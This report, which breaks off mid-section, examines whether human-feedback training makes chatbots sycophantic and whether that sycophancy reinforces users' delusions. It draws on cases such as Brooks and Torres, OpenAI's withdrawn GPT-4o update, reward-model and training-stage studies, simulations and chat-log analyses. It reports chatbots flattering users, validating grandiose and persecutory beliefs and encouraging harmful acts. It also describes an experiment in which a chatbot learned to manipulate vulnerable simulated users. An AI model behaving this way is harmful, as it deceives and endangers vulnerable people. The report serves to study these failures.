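# Does sycophancy from human-feedback training make chatbots reinforce users' delusions?

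## The claim, the reported cases and how chatbots are trained

Since early 2025, some people who talk at length with AI chatbots such as ChatGPT have become very confident in strange beliefs. Some thought they had made a world-changing discovery, received a revelation or woken a conscious machine. Journalists often call these episodes "AI psychosis" or "delusional spirals". A common explanation is that companies train chatbots to give answers people like, and because people like agreement, the chatbots learn to go along with whatever a user believes, even beliefs a friend would question.

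### Two cases

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) describes the case of Eugene Torres, drawing on New York Times reporting. Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. Within weeks he believed that he was living in a false universe and could escape only by "unplugging his mind from this reality". On the chatbot's advice he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family, but he survived. Suspecting at some point that the chatbot was only telling him what he wanted to hear did not stop him.

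Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter in Ontario, asked ChatGPT for a simple explanation of pi for his son, and the conversation moved on to number theory and physics. Eight hours in, he asked whether he was crazy. The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain* quotes ChatGPT as answering that he sounded like someone "asking the kinds of questions that stretch the edges of human understanding". ChatGPT told him that he had built a mathematical framework that could change the world and urged him to warn government agencies. CBS News' *She waited for a soulmate who never showed up* reports that it then told him those agencies were watching him. Brooks wrote to the US National Security Agency and the Canadian police, who did not reply. Over about a month he stopped eating, his work suffered and he saw less of his sons. The framework was a mixture of real mathematics and nonsense.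 When he understood this, he "told the bot off", and he later sued OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT.

According to published accounts, neither Brooks nor Torres had a history of mental illness, which is one reason both cases became famous. But a press account of someone's psychiatric history is weaker evidence than a clinical one, and two striking cases cannot show what usually happens.

### How many cases, and what the law has made of them

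The Human Line Project, a support group, has the largest collection of such stories. Etienne Brisson, a young Quebec entrepreneur, founded it in the spring of 2025 after his uncle fell in love with a chatbot companion and ended up in a psychiatric hospital. Brisson gathered the first accounts from Reddit, where people like Brooks were posting theirs, and others then came to the group with their own. Chandra and colleagues put the total at almost 300 in February 2026. By April the group had 376 self-reported cases, according to an Observer investigation that appears as Pulitzer Center's *AI Psychosis* (2026). The latest exact count is 414 cases from 31 countries by May, a BBC figure repeated in Asia Business Daily's *Went Outside at Dawn Armed, Threatened Wife*.

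The group's count covers people who recognised themselves in a news story or forum post and got in touch. It will rise with publicity whether or not the problem grows, and it doesn't show how many chatbot users had no trouble. The group also works with lawyers who are suing AI companies, so it has a stake in the answer. None of this makes the accounts untrue. Some members also shared their full chat logs, which are much better evidence than recollection and made a Stanford study of 19 users possible.

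In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, or about 560,000 people out of 800 million. The estimate cannot separate users who were already manic from any whom the chatbot made worse.

Brooks's lawsuit is one of dozens that private parties have brought against OpenAI, but as of 25 October 2026 no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury, according to Moen's *ai chatbot lawsuits* (2026). In December 2025, 42 US Attorneys General (2025) wrote to thirteen AI companies, blamed training on human feedback for "sycophantic and delusional outputs", and set a January deadline for them to commit to safeguards. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 and eight more states followed on 14 October, alleging that the company designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable and that the chatbot can reinforce delusional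 thinking, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026).

### How a chatbot is trained

The attorneys general put the blame on one particular stage of training, so it helps to know what happens before it.

A language model is first trained to predict text. Developers run a vast body of text through it and adjust its internal numbers so that it gives a higher probability to the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The result is called a base model, and it only continues text. Suppose someone types, "I've found that the digits of pi start repeating after ten billion places, so bank encryption is broken. Is this as big as I think?" A base model might continue with an answer, more questions like these, or a forum thread in which strangers mock the writer, because its training text includes similar messages followed by each of these.

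The second stage is supervised fine-tuning. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the developers train the model to imitate them, using the same next-word method as before. The model now reliably answers prompts. It could give an agreeing answer to the pi question, such as "Yes. You've seen something professional mathematicians missed, and the banks need to hear about it." It could also give a correcting answer, such as "No. Pi is irrational, so its digits never settle into a repeating block, and bank encryption doesn't depend on them anyway." Which answer is more likely at this stage depends on the base model and the examples. If the people who wrote the examples were always encouraging, the model will pick up some of that encouragement before anyone has rated its answers.

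Human-feedback training comes after that. Judging an answer is easier than writing one, so developers show raters pairs of answers and ask which is better. They then fit a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It gives each answer a score r, and the usual formula ties scores to choices like this:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

If 60 of 100 raters prefer the answer that agrees with the user about pi, the formula puts its score about 0.41 above the other answer's. That one number doesn't show why they preferred it. They may have liked its warmth or fluency, or may not have known whether pi repeats.

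In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the chatbot produces answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the chatbot so that high-scoring answers become more probable. They usually add a penalty for straying too far from the model they had after supervised fine-tuning. The ideal end point of this procedure has a simple form, where p₀ is the probability of an answer before the stage, p its probability afterwards, and β the strength of the penalty:

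p(answer) ∝ p₀(answer) × exp(r(answer) / β)

Suppose the two answers about pi started out equally likely. With β at 1, the chatbot would agree 60% of the time, matching the raters. With β at 0.1, a weaker penalty, it would agree about 98% of the time, turning a mild preference among raters into a near-rule. These figures only illustrate a tendency, because real training never quite reaches this end point and a real reward model has to cover millions of prompts at once. If 60 raters in 100 had instead preferred the correction, the chatbot with β at 0.1 would correct people about 98% of the time.

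Fitting a reward model and then training against it is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. The procedure favours agreement only if the raters do. In *An Echo Chamber of One*, Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues (2026) cite a 2023 study from the AI company Anthropic in which raters preferred answers that matched their own beliefs. They add that companies often outsource the rating to low-paid workers, whose conditions raise doubts about how well anyone checks the facts. Raters who can't check a claim, such as the one about pi, have to judge the answer by its tone.

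Besides paid raters' judgements, companies can train on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that ordinary users click. The pull towards agreement could well be stronger there, because a user who believes he has broken bank encryption has far more reason than a paid rater to like an answer that agrees with him. Approval of a single answer differs from engagement, which is how much and how long people use a product, though many accounts conflate the two. A chatbot could please people with every answer without keeping them on it for hours, and a company might optimise for one without the other.

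### What the words mean

In this report, sycophancy means a chatbot's tendency to agree with, validate or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or sound judgment. This definition describes the behaviour without specifying its cause. The attorneys general instead define sycophancy in terms of a model that "single-mindedly pursues human approval". Using that definition would mean blaming the training before examining the evidence.

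The DSM, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, defines a delusion roughly as a fixed belief that does not change in light of contrary evidence. Nielsen and Osler (2026) note in *Rethinking AI Psychosis* that this definition does not clearly separate delusions from religious experience, superstition and conspiracy thinking. It also fits some of the famous cases badly, since Brooks eventually gave up his discovery. His case is better described by the looser term delusional spiral, which means a long exchange in which a user grows steadily more confident of a false belief, whether or not the user is ill. Chandra and colleagues define this precisely by tracking the probability a user assigns to a false hypothesis from message to message. They call the spiral catastrophic once that probability passes a set threshold, which is 99% in their main simulations.

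AI-associated psychosis is the clinical term for psychotic symptoms that begin or get worse alongside heavy chatbot use, though it is not a recognised diagnosis. Au Yeung and colleagues chose the term over the popular "AI psychosis" because it links the symptoms to chatbot use without implying that one caused the other.

Clinicians dispute the popular label for several reasons. Most of the reported patients have delusions and little else; hallucinations are rare and disordered speech is not prominent, so some researchers prefer the term "AI-associated delusions". Nielsen and Osler, who draw on philosophy and the study of psychopathology, think the label lumps together conditions that need different treatment, from schizophrenia to brief episodes that clear up within weeks. They also doubt that the phenomenon is new, since delusions have featured the technology of their day for at least two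 centuries. In 1810 a physician described James Tilly Matthews, who believed that a mechanical "air loom" was influencing him. Their main objection is that "AI-induced psychosis" implies that AI causes the psychosis, and they compare the term to "job loss psychosis". A frightening name may also keep people from telling a doctor or relative about their chatbot use.

Au Yeung and colleagues, however, make a reasonable case that a name prompts doctors to ask new patients about chatbots, gives researchers common criteria and puts pressure on the companies. They also make the fair point that these cases differ from older ones, because Matthews's loom was only the subject of his delusion, whereas a chatbot can add to one. That difference would justify studying these cases separately, but it doesn't show whether a chatbot started any of them.

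### Two links and a rival view

The common explanation is that training on human feedback makes chatbots sycophantic and that sycophancy strengthens delusions. Either claim could be true without the other. Chatbots might flatter people because the text they learned from is full of flattery, in which case changing the raters would not fix it. Or the training might cause all the flattery while something else, such as memory or the length of conversations, strengthens the delusions. Micky Small, a Los Angeles writer whom ChatGPT sent to meet a soulmate who did not exist, says her spiral began the month ChatGPT became able to draw on all her past conversations. The psychiatrist John Torous suspects that safeguards weaken when a conversation runs to thousands of messages.

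Stevie Chancellor, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, gave the common view in Scientific American's *Truth, Romance and the Divine*. She said that agreeableness is the main design feature behind the delusions, and that it arises because models "get rewarded for aligning with responses that people like".

The rival view is that the main cause lies in the user, who steers the conversation or was already vulnerable when it began. Nielsen and Osler lean this way, suspecting that chatbots mostly aggravate existing problems, which may also have led people to use them so intensely. They reason that if chatbots could produce psychosis in people with no existing problems, clinics would be seeing far more of it, given how many people use them. That is a good argument against a large effect on everybody, but it does little to rule out a rare effect or a chatbot making a mild condition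 severe. Joseph Pierre, a psychiatrist at the University of California, San Francisco, takes a position in between. In *Chatbots Lead Users Into Rabbit Holes* he says the troubling cases are rare and more likely in people with existing mental-health problems, but that there is evidence of them in people without any, typically those who spend "hours and hours on end" with a chatbot and go without company, sleep or even food.

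## The view that human feedback teaches chatbots to agree

In 2021, before ChatGPT was released, the researcher Ajeya Cotra suggested that models trained on people's judgements might learn to give answers that appeal to those people but are wrong. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024) tested this idea on commercial chatbots in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, an Anthropic study that first circulated in 2023. Later work that attributes sycophancy to human feedback usually relies on this study.

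### What the Anthropic study found

The researchers gave four tasks to two versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and Meta's LLaMA 2. The assistants praised an argument, poem or maths solution more when users said they liked it or had written it than when users said nothing about it. When users replied to a correct answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and sometimes switched to a wrong answer. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users hesitantly suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with LLaMA 2 affected most. When users credited a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often analysed it as that poet's work, although they could identify the real author when asked.

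All five had gone through human-feedback training, so these results could not show whether the training was responsible. Sharma and colleagues therefore examined 15,000 pairs of answers in which a person had marked the better one. They had GPT-4 label how the two answers differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and fitted a statistical model to predict people's choices from the labels. It got 71.3% of unseen choices right, about as many as a large reward model trained on the same data.

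Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer won, though not always the best. The effect was modest, since no single feature raised an answer's chance of winning from 50% to more than about 56% with everything else equal. Truthfulness also helped an answer win.

The researchers also collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. They compared a persuasive answer that agreed with the user against a bare correction and a correction that explained the mistake. Claude 2's reward model scored the agreeing answer above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the agreeing answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it still scored the agreeing answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also usually chose the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions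 got harder.

The 95% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the bare correction was a curt sentence like "that doesn't seem right to me", while the agreeing answer was the best of 4,096 attempts. The two answers differed in effort as much as in truthfulness. The 45% figure is more informative, since both answers gave reasons, although only the agreeing one was selected this way. The crowd-workers had no internet access and were judging answers about misconceptions they did not hold themselves. Their choices therefore show how well strangers can spot a persuasive falsehood, not whether people reward agreement with their own beliefs.

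Optimising answers for the reward model's score had mixed effects on sycophancy. When Sharma and colleagues drew up to 32 answers from a model and kept the one with the highest score, the model was less likely to repeat users' wrong answers and their mistakes about who wrote a poem. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to give biased feedback and to repeat mistakes about who wrote a poem. Some sycophancy was present before reinforcement learning began, so the researchers concluded that earlier stages of training probably contribute to it.

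They fault the reward model because one that firmly penalised sycophancy should have trained it out, and this one did not. When they added a request for truthfulness to the start of the conversations it scored, the answers it scored highest became less sycophantic. The reward model could evidently detect sycophancy but normally gave it too little weight.

The study tested facts and feedback in exchanges of a few messages, and none of them involved a delusion. A mistake about who wrote a poem is very different from the conviction that one is living in a false universe.

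### How training can amplify a small preference

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how a seemingly small six-point advantage could produce a chatbot that flatters everyone. They start from the same ideal end point as the earlier formula, in which training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here, though, β measures how hard training pushes towards high rewards, so it is one divided by the earlier penalty strength.

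Suppose a model initially agrees with a false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. If agreement earns a reward of 1, correction earns 0, and β is 1, the weight of agreement rises to 0.3 × e, or about 0.82, while the weight of correction stays at 0.7. Dividing 0.82 by the total of 1.52 gives 54%, so the model now usually agrees with the belief. If the rewards are reversed, agreement falls to 14%.

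Training harder, with β at 3, raises the 54% to 90%. A model that agreed only 1% of the time before training would still agree less than 3% of the time with β at 1, because training multiplies its existing tendency to agree. An answer with the six-point advantage, which wins 56 comparisons in 100, has a reward only about 0.24 higher than its rival's. With β at 10, that difference is enough to take a model from agreeing half the time to agreeing 92% of the time.

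Training can make a chatbot agree more often even when correcting users earns a higher average reward. Suppose every correction earns 1, while nineteen in twenty agreeing answers earn 0 and the twentieth, which is exceptionally flattering, earns 5. Agreement then earns only 0.25 on average, and gentle training makes it slightly less common. But with β at 1, the rare high-reward answers outweigh the rest, and agreement rises from 30% to 57%. Shapira and colleagues prove that such reversals can happen, so a company could check that corrections earn more on average and still end up with a more sycophantic chatbot.

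They also measured how often publicly available reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong guess or an objection to the right answer, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. The agreeing answers had a higher average score on 30–40% of the prompts, and the correcting answers scored higher on the rest. The researchers then drew several answers to each prompt from a different model and kept the one with the highest score. As they drew more answers, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others.

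So the same training can make a chatbot more accurate about one false belief and more likely to agree with another. The mathematics describes an ideal that real training only approaches, and the experiment supports its prediction about the direction of the change more than about its size. The prompts were again trivia and common misconceptions, so it is unknown whether training would make a chatbot more accurate about a belief like Torres's or more likely to agree with it.

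Shapira and colleagues also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt rates the answer, as ChatGPT users do when they click thumbs-up.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI ran something like that test by accident when it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The update made the chatbot noticeably more sycophantic. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI thinks this reward and the update's other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which "had been holding sycophancy in check". It also thinks the users' clicks probably amplified the shift.

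Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, but some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it because of the users' response, and later called that the wrong decision. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and the next day it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first public explanation, said that the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

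This is the best evidence from a real product that users' approval can make a chatbot sycophantic. The favourable test matters as much as the failure, because it showed that people liked the version OpenAI soon had to withdraw. But the update also changed how the model used memory and brought in newer data. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic. OpenAI didn't report a trial of the update without the thumbs-up reward in either statement, and that trial would be needed to separate the causes. Researchers have since compared GPT-4o with later models on delusional prompts, but comparing finished products can't isolate the effect of one reward either.

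The faulty version was also in use for less than a week, while Brooks's spiral lasted about a month and Torres's beliefs took weeks to form. The update therefore cannot account for the whole of either case, though a few days of it could have made an existing spiral worse. Human-feedback training in general could still have contributed, because the versions before and after the update also went through reinforcement learning, and OpenAI lists whether users like an answer among the things it ordinarily considers when it sets rewards. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but it may still have been sycophantic.

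### Does the sycophancy start earlier?

If people's preferences are the main cause, a model should be much less sycophantic just before it trains on them than just after. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues checked this in November 2026 on three open models whose developers had published a copy from every stage of training. They looked at preference training, which is broader than human-feedback training because it includes any training on pairs of better and worse answers, whether people or machines ranked them.

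They used three tests. One measured how often a model gave up a correct answer in maths or medicine when a user argued back, sometimes with invented evidence. Another measured how often it sided with a user's stated opinions. The third measured how often it responded to requests for personal advice by validating the user's feelings, avoiding direct guidance or accepting a questionable premise. The figures are percentages of sycophantic answers.

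| Test | Model | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
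| Flatters in personal advice | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| | Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

After supervised fine-tuning, every model already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy it showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only 4 of the 9 comparisons, by 4.2 points on average. The large increases in flattering advice, between 27 and 35 points, came during or before fine-tuning. OLMo 3's largest increase in siding with users' opinions, 11.7 points, came in a final stage that rewards answers a computer can check and uses no preferences.

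Some changes were larger than the averages. Yang and colleagues tested OLMo 3 on posts from a Reddit forum where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Preference training raised the share of replies that validated the writer's feelings from 74% to 88%, but cut the share that accepted the writer's framing from 88% to 71%. A chatbot that is warmer but questions the premise more often could well be better for someone with a delusion.

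These results rule out the simplest version of the claim, in which a neutral model becomes sycophantic once it is trained on raters' preferences. They are weaker evidence about ChatGPT. The models are small, with between 3 and 8 billion parameters, and none was trained on end users' ratings, the kind of feedback that OpenAI suspects contributed to the GPT-4o failure. (Other researchers have approximated such training with simulated users.) In OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, people did not choose the preferred answers. Other models wrote the answers, and either a GPT model judged them or the developers assumed that a large model's answer was better than a tiny one's.

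Human preferences could also enter earlier, through the fine-tuning data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that leading commercial models, which had already gone through preference training, wrote a sizable part of the fine-tuning examples. A small model that imitates them could pick up sycophancy that they learned from human raters. OpenAI likewise says that "humans or existing models" write its fine-tuning answers. Yang and colleagues could not trace this influence because the companies do not publish their training recipes. As a first check, they scored a dataset of human preferences on their internal measure of sycophancy, and it scored lower than the fine-tuning data. This is only weak evidence against the idea, because one dataset is little evidence of what commercial raters reward.

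Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, found sycophancy passing between models in this way, though during preference training. They asked OLMo 3 factual questions and then objected to its correct answers, usually without naming an alternative. The model abandoned its correct answers 12% of the time after supervised fine-tuning and 32% after preference training, a much larger rise than Yang and colleagues found with their more elaborate rebuttals. The rate fell slightly in Tülu 3.

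Preference training made OLMo 3 more sycophantic because of which models wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, a large model wrote the preferred answer and a tiny one wrote the rejected answer, and the large model was 22.5 times as likely to give in to objections. OLMo 3 learned this tendency even though the pairs contained almost no examples of anyone giving in and the preferred answers were no more agreeable than the rejected ones. When the researchers trained on these pairs with the labels reversed, the rate of giving in dropped to 0.6%. So preference training can add a good deal of sycophancy even when no rater rewards agreement.

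This also weakens Yang and colleagues' argument that fine-tuning must matter more because it uses 7 to 43 times as many examples. An example can have a larger effect in a pair than alone: when Blank and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo 3 on only the preferred answers, sycophancy rose by less than half as much as when they trained it on pairs of preferred and rejected answers.

Studies of base models disagree even more. Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, found that four of five base models followed misleading hints less than 5% as often as their finished versions did. This suggests that later training is responsible, but it doesn't separate the effects of fine-tuning and preference training. The exception, Qwen2.5, followed hints more often as a base model than as a finished one. This may be partly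 because its developers had used earlier chatbots to filter its training text and write some of it.

In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (October 2026), Yao, Parihar and colleagues argue that researchers have been measuring two behaviours with different origins, leaning towards a claim in the question and dropping an answer because the user objects. They studied 13 versions of models from five lines of development. Every base model leaned towards a claim in the question, such as "I think the answer is B", and a professor's claim moved it more than an unreliable stranger's. Base models mostly kept their answers when a user merely doubted them, but every model with later training gave way more often.

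That habit was already present after supervised fine-tuning. In Tülu 3 it peaked at that stage and preference training reduced it, whereas in OLMo 2 it grew at every stage. When the user named another answer, the trained models switched on 61–100% of the questions they had got right, and most switched almost as readily when they had been sure. This resembles a delusional spiral more than leaning towards a hint does, because the chatbot has already said the right thing and gives it up when the user won't accept it.

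Also in October, Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested 741 copies of models from 30 lines of development. They gave each model a short moral story, inserted a verdict as if the model had already given it, and had the user disagree. In most lines, the model yielded to the user even before fine-tuning, and later training raised or lowered the average, typically by about 11 points. This seems to contradict Yao and colleagues, but a model may abandon an inserted verdict more easily than an answer it generated itself.

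The training text for base models may also now include instruction-style examples. In OLMo 3, a user's disagreement at first raised the chance that the model would change its verdict by 24 percentage points. Within 2,000 training steps after the developers added such examples, the increase had grown to 59 points. Sycophancy that appears before fine-tuning may therefore still come from examples of how an assistant should behave.

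For delusions, a chatbot's average sycophancy matters less than which beliefs it gives way on, and Huang and Cai found that later training stages played a larger role in the latter. A base model's behaviour predicted little about which questions its finished version would yield on. In the model lines that used supervised fine-tuning, the fine-tuned version predicted part of the pattern, and the version after preference training usually predicted most of it. In one story, someone put peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. When the user disagreed with the verdict, the chance that the chatbot Hermes 3 would change it rose from 12% to 94%. For Meta's own chatbot, built on the same base model, it rose from 49% to 60%. Preference training could therefore make a chatbot much more likely to give way on a particular delusion without changing its average sycophancy, though none of these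 studies tested delusions.

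## The view that seeking approval and engagement feeds delusions

Users with a grandiose idea, such as believing they have made a great discovery, are usually glad to hear that they are right, so they may give an agreeing answer a thumbs-up, keep talking and come back the next day. If the company tunes its chatbot on any of those signals, the chatbot will agree more often. The users then grow surer of the idea and have even more reason to like the next agreeing answer.

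Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper calling for chatbots that serve people's long-term well-being, that raters judge an answer on the spot, while the harm from a spiral builds up over days or weeks, as people lose sleep and withdraw from their families. The ratings therefore don't reflect whether a pleasant conversation should have ended hours earlier.

Some evidence supports the idea that grandiose users are the typical case. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026) covers 185 survey reports of mental-health harm linked to chatbots and identifies delusions in 102 of them, including grandiose beliefs in 58 and persecutory beliefs in 35. The argument fits the persecutory cases less well, because someone who thinks the police are watching him may be relieved that a chatbot believes him, but it is unpleasant to be told he is right. Only 59 of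 the 185 reports described a chatbot validating the person's beliefs, although people recounting a crisis may leave that out.

### Approval and time spent

The evidence that companies train on approval is much better than the evidence that they train on time spent. OpenAI trained on users' ratings in the GPT-4o update, but according to its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), the company does not measure success by time or clicks, and cares more about whether users leave "having done what you came for". On the day it published this, OpenAI began showing reminders to take a break during long sessions.

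In the same statement, OpenAI says it pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because returning shows that they find ChatGPT useful. But return visits are a form of engagement, and someone in a delusional spiral may well return every day. OpenAI doesn't say whether this measure affects how it trains its models. Anderson and colleagues argue that retention targets and charging by usage push companies towards validating users, but they infer this from incentives, which doesn't show that OpenAI rewarded ChatGPT for long conversations.

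Training on user ratings alone could feed delusions, even if a company doesn't train on time spent, provided the users most at risk give high ratings to the answers that harm them.

### What training on users' ratings can do

Before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They took a small, safety-trained chatbot from Meta and had other language models play its users and rate its answers. They trained the chatbot on the ratings, then repeated the process with new conversations.

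In one setting, users told the chatbot about a harmful urge, such as a temptation to take drugs, and rated it well if it encouraged them. The chatbot began encouraging them within a few rounds of training. In another setting, users asked political questions that revealed their opinions, and the chatbot came to agree with even the most extreme ones.

Williams and colleagues then made the therapy conversations more realistic by having only a small minority of users reward encouragement. The background notes for these users included hints that they were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, while the notes for everyone else described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encourage their harmful urges, while giving the rest ordinary advice. A company that looked only at average behaviour could easily miss this. The trained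 models often scored no worse than before on standard sycophancy tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in others the chatbot learned subtler manipulation.

The researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful answers, so the experiment cannot show how many real users do. It shows that if such users exist and can be identified from their messages, training on ratings can make a chatbot give harmful answers specifically to them. Each therapy conversation contained only one message and one answer, so there was no time for a user's belief to grow.

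Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence on real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, they used an automated tool to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for those that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Fewer than one in a thousand had a severe potential to distort beliefs. In some of those, Claude validated stories of persecution or claims to a grand spiritual identity with words like "CONFIRMED". The potential for distortion usually grew as the conversation went on, and users seldom checked whether what they were told was true.

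In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe potential for harm received a thumbs-up more often than average, as the approval argument predicts. The researchers also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes scored the more harmful answer higher. But most people never rate a conversation, and those who do may differ from the rest. The finding shows that training on these ratings would push a chatbot in the wrong direction, but not that Anthropic trained on them.

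### How agreement could build a false belief

Even if training makes a chatbot agree with a deluded user, the agreement might not strengthen the belief much, because a sensible person could discount it as flattery. Chandra and colleagues used a mathematical model to test whether a perfectly rational user would be safe from this kind of reinforcement.

In their model, vaccines are safe, but the user is unsure and starts out 50% confident that they are. In each round she voices an opinion, and the more she believes something, the more likely she is to voice it. The chatbot looks at two relevant facts and mentions one. Each fact has a 60% chance of suggesting that vaccines are safe and a 40% chance of suggesting they aren't, as a news story about a child's severe allergic reaction might. The user then updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light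 of evidence.

A fact that points to the falsehood is 1.5 times as likely if the falsehood is true (60% against 40%), so it multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5. A fact that points to the truth divides them by 1.5. If she has heard n more facts for the falsehood than against it, then:

odds on the falsehood = starting odds × 1.5ⁿ

If a user starts at even odds, 12 extra facts bring the odds to about 130 to 1, a probability of over 99%. With an impartial chatbot, which picks one of the two facts at random, fewer than 1% of users ever reach those odds.

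A sycophantic chatbot picks whatever information best supports the opinion the user has just voiced, and invents it if necessary. Chandra and colleagues varied the share of sycophantic answers from none to all and simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level. Catastrophic spirals, in which the user reaches 99% confidence in a false belief, were significantly more common even when only 10% of answers were sycophantic. When every answer was sycophantic, half the simulated users ended up in a spiral. The other half became just as sure of the truth, because the chatbot had agreed with them too. A chatbot that invented facts at random also caused spirals, but fewer.

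Stopping a chatbot from inventing facts helps but does not solve the problem. Suppose a sycophantic chatbot chooses between two true facts, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. Both point to the truth only 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), so when the user voices the falsehood, the chatbot can find a fact that supports it 64% of the time. An impartial chatbot would mention such a fact 40% of the time. When the user voices the truth, the sycophantic chatbot mentions a fact for the falsehood only 16% of the time. If she is 50% sure of the falsehood, these effects cancel out, and she drifts towards the truth as quickly as she would with an impartial chatbot. But once she is more than about 71% sure, she voices the falsehood so often that most of the facts she hears support it. Hearing three more facts for the falsehood than against it is enough to take her past that point.

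The researchers also simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often it is. Spirals became much rarer. They were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot if the chatbot could invent facts and 10% to 50% of its answers were sycophantic. Above 50%, the user noticed the constant agreement and stopped trusting the chatbot. Selective truths were harder to detect, and a chatbot that used them put a warned user at greater risk than one that made things up.

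So a spiral does not require a foolish or ill user. But the model covers a single yes-or-no belief, and the simulated user gets no information from friends, doctors or a search engine, which could supply facts against it. Few people start out 50% sure, as the simulated user does, that they live in a false universe. Someone who starts at 1% would need 23 extra facts to pass 99%. Chandra and colleagues do report that a more sceptical starting point makes spirals rarer without changing which chatbots are riskier. The simulations also take the chatbot's sycophancy as given, so they don't test whether human feedback produced it.

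### What the chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines real chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The users or their relatives supplied the logs, partly through the Human Line Project. The logs contain 391,562 messages, and most of those whose model could be identified were exchanged with GPT-4o. The researchers chose 28 features, such as a user expressing a delusion or a chatbot claiming to be sentient, and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label every message for them.

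On average across participants, 37.5% of the chatbot's messages described the user or the user's ideas as having grand significance. One told a user that his idea was the kind that "becomes multibillion-dollar IP". The chatbots endorsed delusional ideas in 29% of their messages and users in 16% of theirs, though these shares don't show who introduced the ideas. Chatbots dismissed contrary evidence in only about 3% of messages.

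The figure for grand significance is not very reliable. When the researchers checked a sample of 20 messages by hand, they agreed with only 4 of the 13 that Gemini labelled this way, and they often disagreed with one another. The label for praise and encouragement, which Gemini applied to 65% of chatbot messages, was much more reliable; the researchers agreed with it in 15 of 18 cases.

Moore and colleagues put the overall share of sycophantic messages at more than 80% in their text but more than 70% in their chart caption. The lower figure is safer to use, but even that overstates flattery, because they count a plain summary of what the user said as sycophancy. Chatbots also summarise and encourage when helping with ordinary tasks such as tax returns. Without a comparison group of ordinary users, the study cannot show that these chatbots were unusually sycophantic. The participants had also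 chosen to come forward, and the researchers left out logs without signs of delusion.

The study also bears on engagement. For each feature, the researchers fitted this regression, where b₁ measures how the feature relates to the length of the rest of the conversation:

log(messages remaining) = b₀ + b₁ × (feature present) + b₂ × (share of conversation completed)

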